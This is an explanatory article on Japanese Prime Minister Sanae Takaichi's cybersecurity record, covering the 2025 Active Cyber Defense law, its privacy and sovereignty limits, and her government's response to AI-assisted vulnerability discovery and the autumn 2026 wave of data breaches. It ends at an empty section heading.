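# Sanae Takaichi on cybersecurity, active cyber defense and AI-enabled threats

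## What did Takaichi say about cyber defense before she became prime minister?

Sanae Takaichi has been prime minister since 21 October 2025. She leads the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the past seventy years, and is the first woman to hold either position. Her government inherited new cyber powers from the Active Cyber Defense law, the common name for two acts that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 16 May 2025 under her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba. Takaichi had no part in that government. In a 2026 transcript from the Prime Minister's Office, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, she recalled that in July 2025 she was "simply one member of the House of Representatives".

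Takaichi had dealt with cybersecurity for years before she became prime minister. Under her mentor Shinzo Abe, she was minister for internal affairs and communications, overseeing telecoms and broadcasting, from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2019 to 2020. She also chaired the cybersecurity division of the LDP's Policy Research Council. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sanae Takaichi*, she was minister of state for economic security under Fumio Kishida from 2022 to 2024, a post concerned with protecting essential services, supply chains and sensitive technology from foreign pressure. She ran for the party leadership in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Her campaign statements are the best guide to her own views, because ministers largely speak for the cabinet.

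### Active cyber defense and the constitution

Active cyber defense means finding and stopping a serious cyberattack before it does damage, if necessary by acting on the attacker's own servers. Most cybersecurity, by contrast, is work on one's own machines, such as fixing flaws, watching for intruders and restoring data after a break-in. *どうして能動的サイバー防御が必要なの？* (2025), a public explainer from Japan's Ministry of Defense, ties active cyber defense to attacks that fall short of an armed attack but threaten the security of the state or of critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as electricity, finance, railways and telecoms. The ministry justifies the approach by the volume and growing sophistication of hostile traffic. By its figures, someone tries to attack each monitored internet address about once every 13 seconds.

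Attackers rarely connect to a target directly. More often they go through hijacked machines controlled by a server elsewhere. To stop an attack early, a defender has to notice the suspicious traffic, trace it to that server and enter it. Japanese officials call the last step access and neutralization, the power of the police and the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's armed forces) to enter a server used for an attack and disable it. The ministry's follow-up explainer, *アクセス・無害化措置で自衛隊はなにをするの？* (2025), gives the example of making a malicious program on the server harmless.

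Two articles of the constitution made this difficult. Article 21 guarantees the secrecy of communications, so the state may not read or monitor private messages. But detecting an attack in transit requires examining traffic, most of which belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. The ministry acknowledged the problem in *防衛省・自衛隊は能動的サイバー防御で何をするの？* (2025) and promised that the new system would give due regard to the guarantee.

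Article 9 renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Successive governments have read it as allowing the minimum force needed to repel an armed attack. A cyberattack on a power company would usually not reach that threshold, and the server behind it would usually be abroad. NLI Research Institute (2025), a Japanese research body, cites a survey that traced 99.4 percent of cyberattacks to sources outside Japan. If the Self-Defense Forces broke into such a server in peacetime, they would be acting inside another country's territory without an armed attack on Japan. The institute says lawmakers chose to have the police respond first and the Self-Defense Forces respond in an emergency, and it notes that this arrangement still has an aspect of self-defense.

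### The party proposal

Takaichi's most direct involvement in cyber policy before 2021 was a proposal she led inside the LDP. GR Japan, a public affairs consultancy, credited her with taking the lead in the party's "initial proposal on cybersecurity measures" in a notice about a talk she gave to its International Policy Forum on reducing risks in defense and cybersecurity. It described her as a former communications minister and chair of the party's cybersecurity division. The notice gives the date of the talk as 26 June, without a year. Because she was a former minister at the time, the talk was most likely in 2018 or 2019, between her two terms, although a year after 2020 would also fit.

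GR Japan does not describe the proposal's contents, so its account doesn't show whether Takaichi was already asking for a dedicated cybersecurity agency or for powers to strike back at attackers. Both ideas were circulating in those years. In October 2018, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation called for a Cybersecurity Agency in *サイバー空間の防衛力強化プロジェクト 政策提言*, arguing that a single body had to detect, analyze, judge and respond to attacks for the response to be quick enough.

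Another LDP group, a working team on cybersecurity strategy, came close to proposing active cyber defense in LDP (2020). It wrote that Japan urgently needed to consider legislation for searching out attackers and cutting off the commands that drive an attack. It also wanted a single organization for cybersecurity in the longer term. Much of its argument concerned supply chains. It argued that malware hidden in equipment could spread from one organization to the next, and that Japan should treat it as an infection to contain, as it was then treating COVID-19. The paper is not evidence of Takaichi's own position, despite her earlier role, because the party set up the team in October 2019, when she was already back in the cabinet.

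Her ministry's work in that period was more ordinary. A task force at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reviewed the security of connected devices, 5G networks and public Wi-Fi ahead of the Tokyo Olympics, building on a plan the ministry had published in August 2019, shortly before her return. Such measures make systems harder to attack but do not involve going after the attacker.

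### The "new war" and the missile bases

Takaichi launched her first campaign for the party leadership on 8 September 2021, Reuters reported in *Japan lawmaker Takaichi announces run for party leadership to replace PM Suga* (2021). *More Japanese Hawks Flying in* (2021), a blog post that reproduces a news report of the launch, gives a fuller account of her remarks. "We need to prepare for a new war," she said, adding that an attack on Japan might come in cyberspace or outer space. She warned that satellites might be attacked and undersea cables cut. She promised a government cybersecurity agency and a Japanese counterpart to the American committee that screens foreign investment, to keep technology from leaking to rivals such as China.

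Takaichi made a firm personal commitment to the agency, but it is less clear what powers it would have had. Both of her examples, satellites and cables, are hardware that carries data, and a government can protect them without reading anyone's traffic or entering anyone's server.

Takaichi was more specific about missiles. Japan's defenses then rested on shooting down incoming missiles, and candidates in the 2021 leadership race argued over whether the country should also be able to hit the bases that launched them. *Three hawks and a dove* (Wallace, 2021), an analysis of the race by a scholar of Japanese security policy, reports that Takaichi supported this most clearly. She said Japan needed to be able to retaliate and to prevent follow-up attacks. Besides longer-range missiles, she wanted the country to look at cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electronics,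 as ways to neutralize a missile attack. On television during the race, she argued that whichever side disabled the other's bases first would win. *The “enemy base attack capability,” a hot topic in the presidential election*, by the military journalist Kuroi, reports that she named electromagnetic waves and satellites as the tools, but the remarks he reproduces do not mention cyberattacks.

Two of her rivals objected. Taro Kono, then minister for administrative reform and a former defense minister, called strikes on enemy bases a concept from the Showa era, the imperial reign that ended in 1989. He did not rule the capability out, but he preferred to strengthen deterrence through the alliance with the United States. He and Seiko Noda, another former communications minister, pointed out that Japan could not on its own find and track mobile launchers in North Korea or China, suppress the air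 defenses around them, or keep up operations after a first strike. Wallace agrees with them and adds that even very expensive weapons would not guarantee success.

Kuroi questioned some of the tools Takaichi favored. He argued that Japan would generally not know where to aim before a launch, because North Korea moves its missiles on trucks and trains and hides them in tunnels. A conventional electromagnetic bomb damages only nearby electronics, he added, so a force able to get one close enough to a radar would do better with an ordinary missile. He credited Takaichi with raising a new field of warfare, and he thought the ability to strike would help deter China, which has fleets and coastal airfields within reach of longer-range missiles. His objections to striking bases and to electromagnetic weapons mostly do not address the usefulness of cyberattacks.

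Kishida won the race and Takaichi came third. Her remarks about missile bases were the closest she came in that campaign to endorsing operations on an adversary's computers. They don't show that she already supported active cyber defense, which may well require similar technical skills but is used in different circumstances. She was talking about a war in which an enemy had fired missiles at Japan or was about to, when the argument for self-defense is strongest and the target is military. Active cyber defense applies when there is no armed attack, and the target may be a hijacked computer whose owner knows nothing about it. Kuroi also distinguished the two, treating North Korean cyber sabotage as a job for cyber defense and missiles as the reason for discussing strikes on bases.

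Kono's later career shows that a politician can be skeptical of strikes on enemy bases and still work for active cyber defense. Three years after he dismissed such strikes as outdated, he was the minister who sat with the experts preparing the cyber defense policy.

### Economic security minister and candidate again

The government adopted active cyber defense as policy while Takaichi was in the cabinet. In *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律案*, an outline of the 2025 bills, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat traces them to the National Security Strategy of 16 December 2022. The strategy set the goal of matching or surpassing the main Western countries in responding to cyberattacks, and it listed four things to work on:

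- closer cooperation between the government and private companies
- the use of communications data
- entering and disabling attackers' servers
- a new body to coordinate policy, built out of the existing national cybersecurity center

As a minister, Takaichi shared responsibility for that decision, but Kono, by then digital minister, seems to have handled the preparation of the law. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of the first meeting of the government's expert panel on 7 June 2024, *「サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた有識者会議」（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), list him directly after Prime Minister Kishida on the government side. Its minutes of the third meeting, on 6 August, list him first.

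A month later both were candidates for the leadership. Takaichi launched her campaign on 9 September 2024 with a long list of policy proposals that included cybersecurity, crisis management, food, energy and health, according to The Japan Times (2024). The article mentions no specific cybersecurity measure. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, invited all the candidates to write about foreign policy and published the replies in *New LDP Leadership and The Future of Japan’s Foreign Policy* (Kono, Ishiba and Kato). Takaichi did not contribute an essay. Kono mentioned in his that a bill for active cyber defense was being drafted, and argued that Japan had to improve its cybersecurity greatly if it hoped to join the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States and four other English-speaking countries.

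She did answer Hudson's questions in the next race, in 2025. In her replies, which Walters and Tsujihiro published in *LDP Leadership Election*, she said Japan had to be ready for "new forms of warfare", including cyber, space and electromagnetic warfare, drones and weapons that use AI. She also called for better domestic defense legislation, but didn't mention the cyber law the Diet had passed four months earlier. *Defence tech cooperation a key pillar for Japan's PM*, in Australian Defence Magazine, reports that in her campaign speech on defense she also wanted the armed forces ready for cyber and space warfare and, as in 2021, asked for protection of undersea cables and satellites. The speech focused mainly on defense technology with civilian uses, which she expected to bring economic growth.

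The constitution featured more prominently than cyber policy in the 2025 campaign. In an interview published as Jiji Press' *LDP Candidate Takaichi Focuses on Constitution, Security* (2025), she said she would judge potential coalition partners partly on their attitudes toward constitutional amendment, diplomacy and security, and cyber defense did not come up. The Irish Times' *Japan's next prime minister* (2025) reported that she wanted to scrap Article 9 and change the law so that Japan could attack enemy bases. Removing Article 9 would ease one of the two constitutional difficulties with active cyber defense, but it would not affect the other, which is Article 21's protection of the secrecy of communications.

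### How far back does her support go?

Takaichi's earlier campaign statements closely match one of the four aims of the 2022 strategy. She promised a dedicated cybersecurity agency in 2021, more than a year before the strategy called for a new coordinating body. She also proposed using cyberattacks against missile bases, a method similar to the strategy's plan to disable attackers' servers, but she proposed it for war. In these statements, she did not mention the use of communications data, the part of the strategy that most closely affects citizens' privacy, or use the term "active cyber defense".

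It is therefore fair to call Takaichi a long-standing advocate of stronger cybersecurity, since at least 2021 and probably since the party proposal of 2018 or 2019. These statements do not show that she has long advocated active cyber defense, though she may have. Her support would predate the law if the party proposal asked for powers against attackers' servers, or if she argued for such powers in the Diet during her two years as economic security minister. The evidence of long-standing support is stronger for a national intelligence agency, which Asia Times describes as a long-standing priority of hers.

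## What does the 2025 law allow, and how has her government applied it?

The Active Cyber Defense law took more than two years to prepare, under two of Takaichi's predecessors. Kishida's cabinet set the goal in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, and a preparatory office opened the following month, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), by an expert witness on the bill. The government's panel of 17 outside experts, including law professors, computer scientists, and telecoms and newspaper executives, met from June 2024 and delivered its recommendations on 29 November, after Takaichi had left the cabinet.

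Ishiba's cabinet approved the two bills on 7 February 2025. The lower house passed them with amendments on 8 April, with support from the LDP, its partner Komeito and three opposition parties, and the upper house gave final approval on 16 May. The amendments mostly concerned civil liberties. They added a rule that officials must not unduly restrict the secrecy of communications, a list of figures to report to the Diet, and a review of the law three years after its data provisions take effect.

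### The four parts

The Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act covers cooperation with companies and the use of communications data. The companion act amends older laws to give the police and the Self-Defense Forces new powers and to reorganize the government's cyber bodies. The National Cybersecurity Office (2025), the Cabinet body that coordinates Japan's cyber defense, describes both acts in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*.

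Companies' cooperation with the government is partly compulsory. In July 2025 the government counted 257 designated critical infrastructure operators in 15 sectors, including 48 electricity companies and 64 in finance. Operators must tell the government which products they use in their most important computers, and report any intrusion or warning sign of one. An operator that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of up to 2 million yen (roughly $13,000). In return, the government shares threat information with companies that join a new council and accept a duty of confidentiality. It can also ask suppliers to fix flaws in equipment the operators use.

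The second part lets the prime minister collect communications data to find the machines behind an attack. The third covers access and neutralization.

The fourth part reorganizes the government's cybersecurity bodies. The National Cybersecurity Office replaced a weaker coordinating center in July 2025. Its head, the national cyber director, has the rank of a vice-minister and is also a deputy head of the National Security Secretariat, which serves the prime minister on defense and foreign policy. The prime minister now chairs the government's cybersecurity headquarters, which includes every minister. A separate five-member oversight commission approves and inspects the most intrusive measures. The prime minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of the Diet.

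### An attack on a power company, step by step

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government control a server abroad and are preparing to shut down a Japanese power company. Suppose also that the law is fully in force, which it will not be until late 2027.

If the power company notices the first signs itself, such as an unfamiliar program on a control computer, it must report them to the minister responsible for electricity and to the prime minister. If it has signed a data agreement with the government, officials can also analyze the traffic it receives from abroad. Either side can ask for talks on such an agreement, and the other must take part unless it has a good reason not to, but signing is voluntary.

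The government can also collect data without anyone's consent if at least one end of the communication is outside Japan and the oversight commission approves the collection beforehand. For traffic between Japan and a foreign server, officials must also have grounds to suspect that the server is involved in attacks and show that they could hardly prevent the damage otherwise.

They can also tap traffic that crosses Japan on its way between two other countries. Most cables across the Pacific land in Japan, so the hackers' commands to hijacked machines elsewhere may well pass through it.

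The law does not let officials examine traffic that both starts and ends in Japan. If the hackers attack the power company through a hijacked router in Osaka, officials may examine the commands that reach the router from abroad but not the traffic between the router and the company. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* (2025), an English-language explainer, describes the data as "domestic". This is misleading because the data may come from Japanese carriers but does not include purely domestic traffic.

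A computer program then sorts the collected data before any official sees it. It keeps technical information that appears related to the attack and immediately deletes everything else. The National Cybersecurity Office gives these examples of the dividing line:

| Technical information, which officials may keep if it is relevant | Content, which the program must delete |
|---|---|
| Time of sending and amount of data | Text and subject line of an email |
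| IP addresses, port numbers and domain names | Names and contents of attachments |
| Commands to a computer | Internet phone conversations |
| Type of software | Text and images on a website |

Email addresses count as technical information, but officials must process them so that they no longer identify a person.

If the data lead to the server, the Cabinet Secretariat decides whether the police will act alone or with the Self-Defense Forces. The police can act when they find traffic that is, or appears to be, part of an attack, leaving it alone would risk serious harm to life, health or property, and the need is urgent. Only specially designated officers have this power, and for a server abroad they must belong to the National Police Agency rather than a local force. They must consult the foreign minister, who checks that the operation complies with international law, and get the oversight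 commission's approval.

The officers can order the server's administrator to stop the attack or stop it themselves. To stop it themselves, they log in remotely, often through the same security hole the hackers used, and look for the attack program. They can then delete it or change the settings to lock the hackers out.

The Self-Defense Forces join in only if the prime minister orders it. The attack must come from abroad, be exceptionally organized and target an important computer, such as one belonging to the state or a critical infrastructure operator. It must also pose a grave danger to national security, and the military must have skills or information that the police cannot do without. The commission that supervises the police must request or agree to the deployment. Even then, soldiers work jointly with the police and need the same approvals. In the power company's case, the order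 would also require that such an attack has already happened. An intrusion to plant malware would presumably qualify, but suspicious activity on a distant server might not, in which case only the police could act at the earliest stage.

If there is no time to get the oversight commission's approval, the officers can act first but must promptly notify the commission afterwards. The commission can then issue recommendations, though it can hardly undo the operation. The office's explainer mentions no such exception for consulting the foreign minister.

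### The timetable

The law takes effect in stages. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by an American security company, gives the main dates:

| Date | What takes effect | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | National Cybersecurity Office and related reorganization | Ishiba |
| 1 April 2026 | Oversight commission | Takaichi |
| 1 October 2026 | Companies' reporting duties; access and neutralization | Takaichi |
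| November 2027 | Collection and use of communications data | Not yet in force |

Recorded Future gives the last date as 23 November 2027, but the government's legal database lists 22 November, according to *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026), an article on the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

For almost fourteen months, the police and the Self-Defense Forces can enter attackers' servers while the government still lacks the data meant to help find those servers. They have to rely on reports from companies, tips from foreign governments and their own investigations. Recorded Future expects the main practical difficulty to be connecting these clues fast enough to recognize a wider campaign and warn its other targets.

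### What Takaichi's government has done

Takaichi's government inherited this timetable and has kept to it. On 23 December 2025, it adopted its own first major cyber policy, a five-year cybersecurity strategy. Takaichi gave instructions on the strategy to Hisashi Matsumoto, then the minister in charge of cybersecurity.

Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection* reports that on 31 July 2026 the government adopted a basic policy to help public bodies and critical infrastructure operators detect threats early. Takaichi told the cybersecurity headquarters that attacks "do not wait for our preparations" and asked for constant improvement to give Japan one of the highest levels of cyber defense in the world. Officials at the headquarters warned of malware that had stayed hidden for long periods deep inside control systems. Waiting for companies to report such attacks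 is of little use, because they do not know about them.

A recent attack on the frozen food maker Nichirei had also disrupted restaurant chains. Food production is not among the 15 sectors whose operators must report incidents. Recorded Future expects attackers to increasingly target companies outside the reporting system, such as suppliers and foreign subsidiaries.

The police and the Self-Defense Forces received their new powers on 1 October 2026. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara, the government's main spokesman, called this an extremely important step for Japan's cyber defense, as TV Asahi (2026) reported in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始*. An unnamed senior figure in the administration, not Takaichi, likened the powers to the ability to strike enemy bases, which she championed in 2021. That comparison fits the law poorly. The police power belongs to the same legal category as taking a knife from someone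 who is threatening people, or entering a house after hearing a scream, as the technology blogger Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*.

Five weeks later, while presenting an emergency package prompted by a series of breaches, Takaichi told Furukawa, by then the cybersecurity minister, to study revising the law. She wanted to strengthen information gathering about attacks on Japan, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She also asked that the government learn of any attack on a critical infrastructure operator within hours if possible, and the same day at the latest. The current rules require a first report "promptly" and a second within 30 days, 日本時事新聞 notes. She didn't say whether she wanted a binding deadline.

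The request came early, as the law is not due for review until about the end of 2030, three years after its data provisions take effect. Pressure to go further also came from outside her party. On 27 October Yuichiro Tamaki, whose Democratic Party for the People had supported the bill, said the new system might already be obsolete, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026).

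### Has anyone used the new powers?

No use of access and neutralization seems to have become public by early December 2026. The closest thing to a test case was a request on 24 October from GMO Internet Group, a Japanese internet company. Hackers had broken into a service that rents servers to currency traders and threatened to keep placing unauthorized trades unless GMO paid. GMO asked the authorities to trace, block and neutralize the hackers' systems. It said this would be the first use of the powers, according to *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (Stan, 2026).

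A company's request does not trigger the powers. In *GMOが緊急要請！能動的サイバー防御で何が変わる？* (2026), KIJIKUL describes the government as cautious and asks whether this was because the damage had already happened. Jxck argues that a victim should report the crime and let the police decide how to respond, just as a burglary victim would report the break-in without asking for roadblocks.

Stan also notes that GMO is not a designated critical infrastructure operator. That would probably rule out action by the Self-Defense Forces, but not, by itself, action by the police. Their power depends on serious harm to people or property, whether or not the victim runs an essential service. Continuing theft from trading accounts might meet that test.

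The lack of news is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the authorities do not announce such operations, according to Jxck. But the oversight commission must tell the Diet how often the police and the Self-Defense Forces asked for approval, how often it agreed, and how often they acted first and notified it later. The first public confirmation of an operation may therefore be a number in one of the commission's reports.

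### Surveillance and the secrecy of communications

The Japanese Communist Party has criticized the law as surveillance that threatens the secrecy of communications. Most of the collection will take place without the consent of the people communicating, and even the voluntary agreements require consent from only one side of a communication. Someone abroad who writes to a participating company will not be asked. Jxck points out that they may never find out, because the law does not require the agreements to be public.

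In reply, the government points to the law's safeguards, which include automatic sorting, immediate deletion, advance approval and continuing inspections. An official who leaks a database of communications faces up to four years in prison. The National Cybersecurity Office also points out that Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia already use foreign-related communications for national security under independent supervision. The expert witness writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation sees no compelling reason to think the law violates the constitution.

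These safeguards largely address the fear that officials will read private messages, but they do less for people who object to the collection itself, since the sorting begins only after the state has the data. The safeguards also depend heavily on the independence of five commissioners appointed by the prime minister, who is legally responsible for collecting the data. Both houses must consent to the appointments, which makes it harder to pack the commission with allies, but this check is weaker when one party controls both houses.

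The exclusion of domestic traffic is perhaps the law's clearest limit. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 23 October 2026, more than a year before any collection is due to start, the LDP asked Takaichi to consider using domestic communications data. Her instructions to Furukawa two weeks later did not mention domestic traffic, but they asked for a study of ways for the National Cybersecurity Office to analyze suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. Such a system could be designed with or without domestic data. A revision that included domestic data would need a new constitutional defense, because the defense of the 2025 law relied partly on excluding it.

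### Servers in other countries

Entering a server abroad without permission may violate the host country's sovereignty. The government does not deny this, but says it would act within international law by relying on doctrines such as necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Necessity applies only if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country.

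Active cyber defense is most useful before an attack has done damage, but a threat is harder to describe as imminent at that stage. And if the country hosting the server would shut it down when asked, breaking in is not the only way to stop the attack. Necessity is easiest to defend when an attack is about to begin and the local authorities are unwilling or too slow to help. The foreign minister's review is meant to screen out operations that fail this test, but it is internal to the government and probably secret.

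Other countries have already taken such measures. The National Cybersecurity Office cites a 2024 American operation that removed malware used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, and action Canada has taken since 2019 against attackers' foreign servers. The Canadian example is more relevant because the American operation dealt with routers inside the United States.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how aggressive Japan's methods may be. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* suggests that the authorities could flood a hostile server with requests until it stops working. The government's own examples, deleting a malicious program or changing settings, are milder. The law permits measures that are normally necessary to prevent the harm, and that wording would be hard to apply to an attack that also disabled an innocent owner's other services.

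### Too few skilled people

In December 2025, Yoichi Iida, the national cyber director, described a shortage of skilled staff. The available estimates are old and cover the whole economy. According to the same explainer, a 2016 survey by a body that certifies security professionals predicted a shortfall of about 170,000 people by 2024, and the economy ministry put it at about 190,000 in 2020. The shortage in security work related to national defense alone may be in the tens of thousands.

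The economy ministry plans to double the number of registered information security specialists to 50,000 by 2030. Since May 2025, a security clearance system has also let vetted people in private companies see classified threat information. Both measures should help companies defend themselves and report attacks properly. They help less with access and neutralization, which needs a few people who can break into an unfamiliar system quickly without damaging it, and who know enough about diplomacy and intelligence to judge the consequences. The government plans for the police and military teams to work in the same building, which would at least let them share the experts they have.

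## What has she said and done about cyberattacks that use AI?

The five-year cybersecurity strategy that Takaichi's cabinet adopted in December 2025 described attacks using AI as a new and increasingly severe risk, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025). These attacks were one of several concerns, along with state-sponsored attacks by China, Russia and North Korea. AI became a much more urgent part of her cyber policy in May 2026 because of an American AI model.

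### Claude Mythos and the "race against time"

Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, is very good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an outsider break in. Governments worried about it because attackers can write programs to exploit the same vulnerabilities that software makers patch. Finding them faster helps attackers more, because an attacker can strike at once, while defenders have to test a patch and install it on every affected machine, which can take weeks or months in a hospital or a power company. A published patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, so unpatched machines become easier to attack.

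Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos to a group of mainly large technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, under a program called Project Glasswing. This gave members a head start in fixing their systems, but few Japanese companies could expect to join.

On 12 May, Takaichi raised the matter at an informal meeting of cabinet members. She told Matsumoto, then the cybersecurity minister, to draw up measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. A deputy government spokesman, quoted in Bernama's *JAPAN TO URGENTLY DEVELOP CYBERSECURITY MEASURES* (2026), said her instruction covered both critical infrastructure operators' response and efforts to find and remove vulnerabilities. The public warning that someone might use Mythos to break into Japanese systems came from Matsumoto.

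Two days later she met Masaaki Taira, who heads the LDP's cybersecurity strategy headquarters and had been Ishiba's minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity. "Finding vulnerabilities (in systems) is a race against time," she told him, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. She added that she was giving instructions to draw up and carry out concrete measures.

Taira gave her an LDP proposal that used more urgent language than she had. The party called the situation an emergency and cited a prediction that an openly available model as good as Mythos was only months away. Anthropic's restrictions would then offer much less protection, because anyone could download a comparable model. The party wanted to start with finance, where systems are closely connected and process transactions in real time, and then move on to other essential services. The Financial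 Services Agency had already brought banks and officials together in what the party called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing.

The party also wanted the Japanese state to have access to Mythos and to later models, including preview versions. Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were already trying to get access. In each case, an American company would decide whether to grant it. Taira has argued that Japan's response needs American technology companies and the White House. It is unclear whether the government got the standing access his party asked for.

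### Project YATA-Shield

The government adopted its measures on 18 May, six days after Takaichi's instruction. They applied to critical infrastructure operators, government bodies and software makers. Officials named the package Project YATA-Shield. The first word stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror among Japan's imperial treasures. The health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* outlines what the government wanted from each group:

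- Executives of infrastructure operators should treat security as a necessary investment, keep track of their equipment, install patches quickly and prepare to recover from a break-in.
- Government bodies should do much the same, with the National Cybersecurity Office auditing them.
- Software makers should use advanced AI to find flaws before they release a product, and deliver patches quickly for flaws they find later.

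The government promised to collect and analyze threat information for the operators, train specialists, and work with other governments and AI companies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The AI Safety Institute, a Japanese government body that evaluates AI models, was to provide technical support. The package consisted largely of warnings and requests, so its success depended on whether companies acted on them.

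Takaichi received a progress report at the cybersecurity headquarters on 31 July. In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, she said that the rapid advance of AI was making an already serious threat worse, and the first of her three instructions was to strengthen the response to that threat. In her opening statement at a press conference four days earlier, also published by the office, she listed cyberattacks among the threats to Japan but mentioned AI only as a technology to invest in.

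### The attacks of autumn 2026

From late September, Japanese companies reported one data breach after another. The victims included the car-sharing service Times Car, brokerages, delivery firms and GMO, whose attackers demanded $50 million. On 28 October the government disclosed a breach of an official website for electricity and gas trading information. In mid-October, *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reported a similar series of breaches in South Korea.

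The best figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, which released preliminary statistics on breaches for the first time. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Period | Reports of breaches through unauthorized access |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 |
| Each month from April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 |
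| 1 April to 16 October 2026 | 2,094 |

The October rate was at least seven times the spring rate. Of these 830 breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, but four affected more than 10 million each. Companies had lost about 260 million personal records since April, more than twice Japan's population, which means many people must be counted several times.

The number of separate attacks probably rose less steeply than the number of reports. When hackers break into a cloud provider, every customer whose data they reach may have to file a report. Companies also report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, and some October reports may concern break-ins from earlier months. But the monthly figures had been climbing since July, so October was not an isolated spike.

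Takaichi's office was slow to treat the breaches as a national problem, according to *後手後手！* (2026), an article in the Japanese magazine FACTA. When the Times Car leak came to light, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara said on 30 September only that the government would watch the situation. The article argues that the office saw the attacks as crimes for investigators to handle until GMO customers reported unauthorized trades. Leaving a single theft of customer data to the police is reasonable, but by 12 October her own party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). Takaichi did not order a package of measures for another two weeks.

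### The October order

Taira returned on 23 October with a second proposal. *自民黨示警「網路有事前夜」* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that draws on the Sankei newspaper, reports that the party said Japan was on the eve of a cyber emergency. The party warned of "saturation attacks", in which AI would let attackers launch more attacks than defenders could process. It asked for an emergency command center under the prime minister's office, market-level pay for specialists and a larger police cyber investigation unit. Takaichi replied that the attacks were getting worse in kind and number, and that her office would lead the response.

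She gave her orders three days later, at the first meeting of a new ministerial group on cybersecurity. According to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office, she wanted victims to get proper help wherever they first asked for it, and every ministry to pass on reports from the industries it oversees, whether or not the companies ran essential services. She also asked for two defensive uses of AI. Experts were to use advanced AI in mock attacks to find weaknesses, and ministries were to bring forward AI-assisted checks of their own systems.

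She also said the government would choose strategically among all its options, including access and neutralization, for responding to attacks whose details it had clarified. Claims Journal's *Japan Takaichi Orders Cybersecurity Measures as Attacks Grow* (2026) noted that she did not elaborate. She left the decision open and did not promise action against the hackers who had attacked GMO.

### The November package

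Ministers approved the emergency package on 6 November, with about 10 billion yen ($63 million) from the government's reserve fund. These were its main measures and their status in early December:

| Measure | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" expert team | Specialists use AI to stage mock attacks and find weaknesses | Due by the end of November; launch unconfirmed |
| Cyber rescue squad | Public and private experts help victims in the first stage of an attack | Secretariat due by the end of March 2027 |
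| Joint response team | The National Cybersecurity Office, other ministries, the police and the Self-Defense Forces help organizations facing serious attacks | Announced |
| Outreach team | Officials contact organizations at risk and check their defenses | Launched on 27 November |
| Access and neutralization | More capability to enter attackers' servers | No publicly known use |
| Website blocking | Forced blocking of sites that display stolen personal data | Under discussion |
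| Data protection rules | Guidelines that press companies to delete data they do not need | Revision planned for January 2027 |

The expert team belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a body under the economy ministry. Its members are also to work with AI developers in friendly countries, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said the team was not meant for active cyber defense, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ* (2026). Its mock attacks would test systems so they could be repaired, and would not target the hackers.

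The outreach team is the clearest new measure to have started. The National Cybersecurity Office contacts organizations that its analysis suggests attackers may target, and checks for suspicious emails, compromised websites and unpatched flaws. 日本時事新聞 reports that the team will have only a few dozen people. That is enough to help selected organizations but not the thousands of smaller companies with similar weaknesses.

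Only about a fifth of the package's money was set aside specifically for AI. In *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), Jxck gives the finance ministry's breakdown: 4.1 billion yen for police equipment, 3.8 billion for the security of the Digital Agency's systems and 2 billion for AI-assisted checks of important government systems. The first of the package's four parts consists mostly of ordinary precautions, and Jxck sums it up as getting everyone to do properly what they should already be doing.

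Little of this would immediately affect access and neutralization. The government promised to strengthen its ability to enter hackers' servers, but the police and the Self-Defense Forces still needed the same approvals. Any wider powers would have to come from the revision of the law that Takaichi asked Furukawa to study.

### What was AI's part in the attacks?

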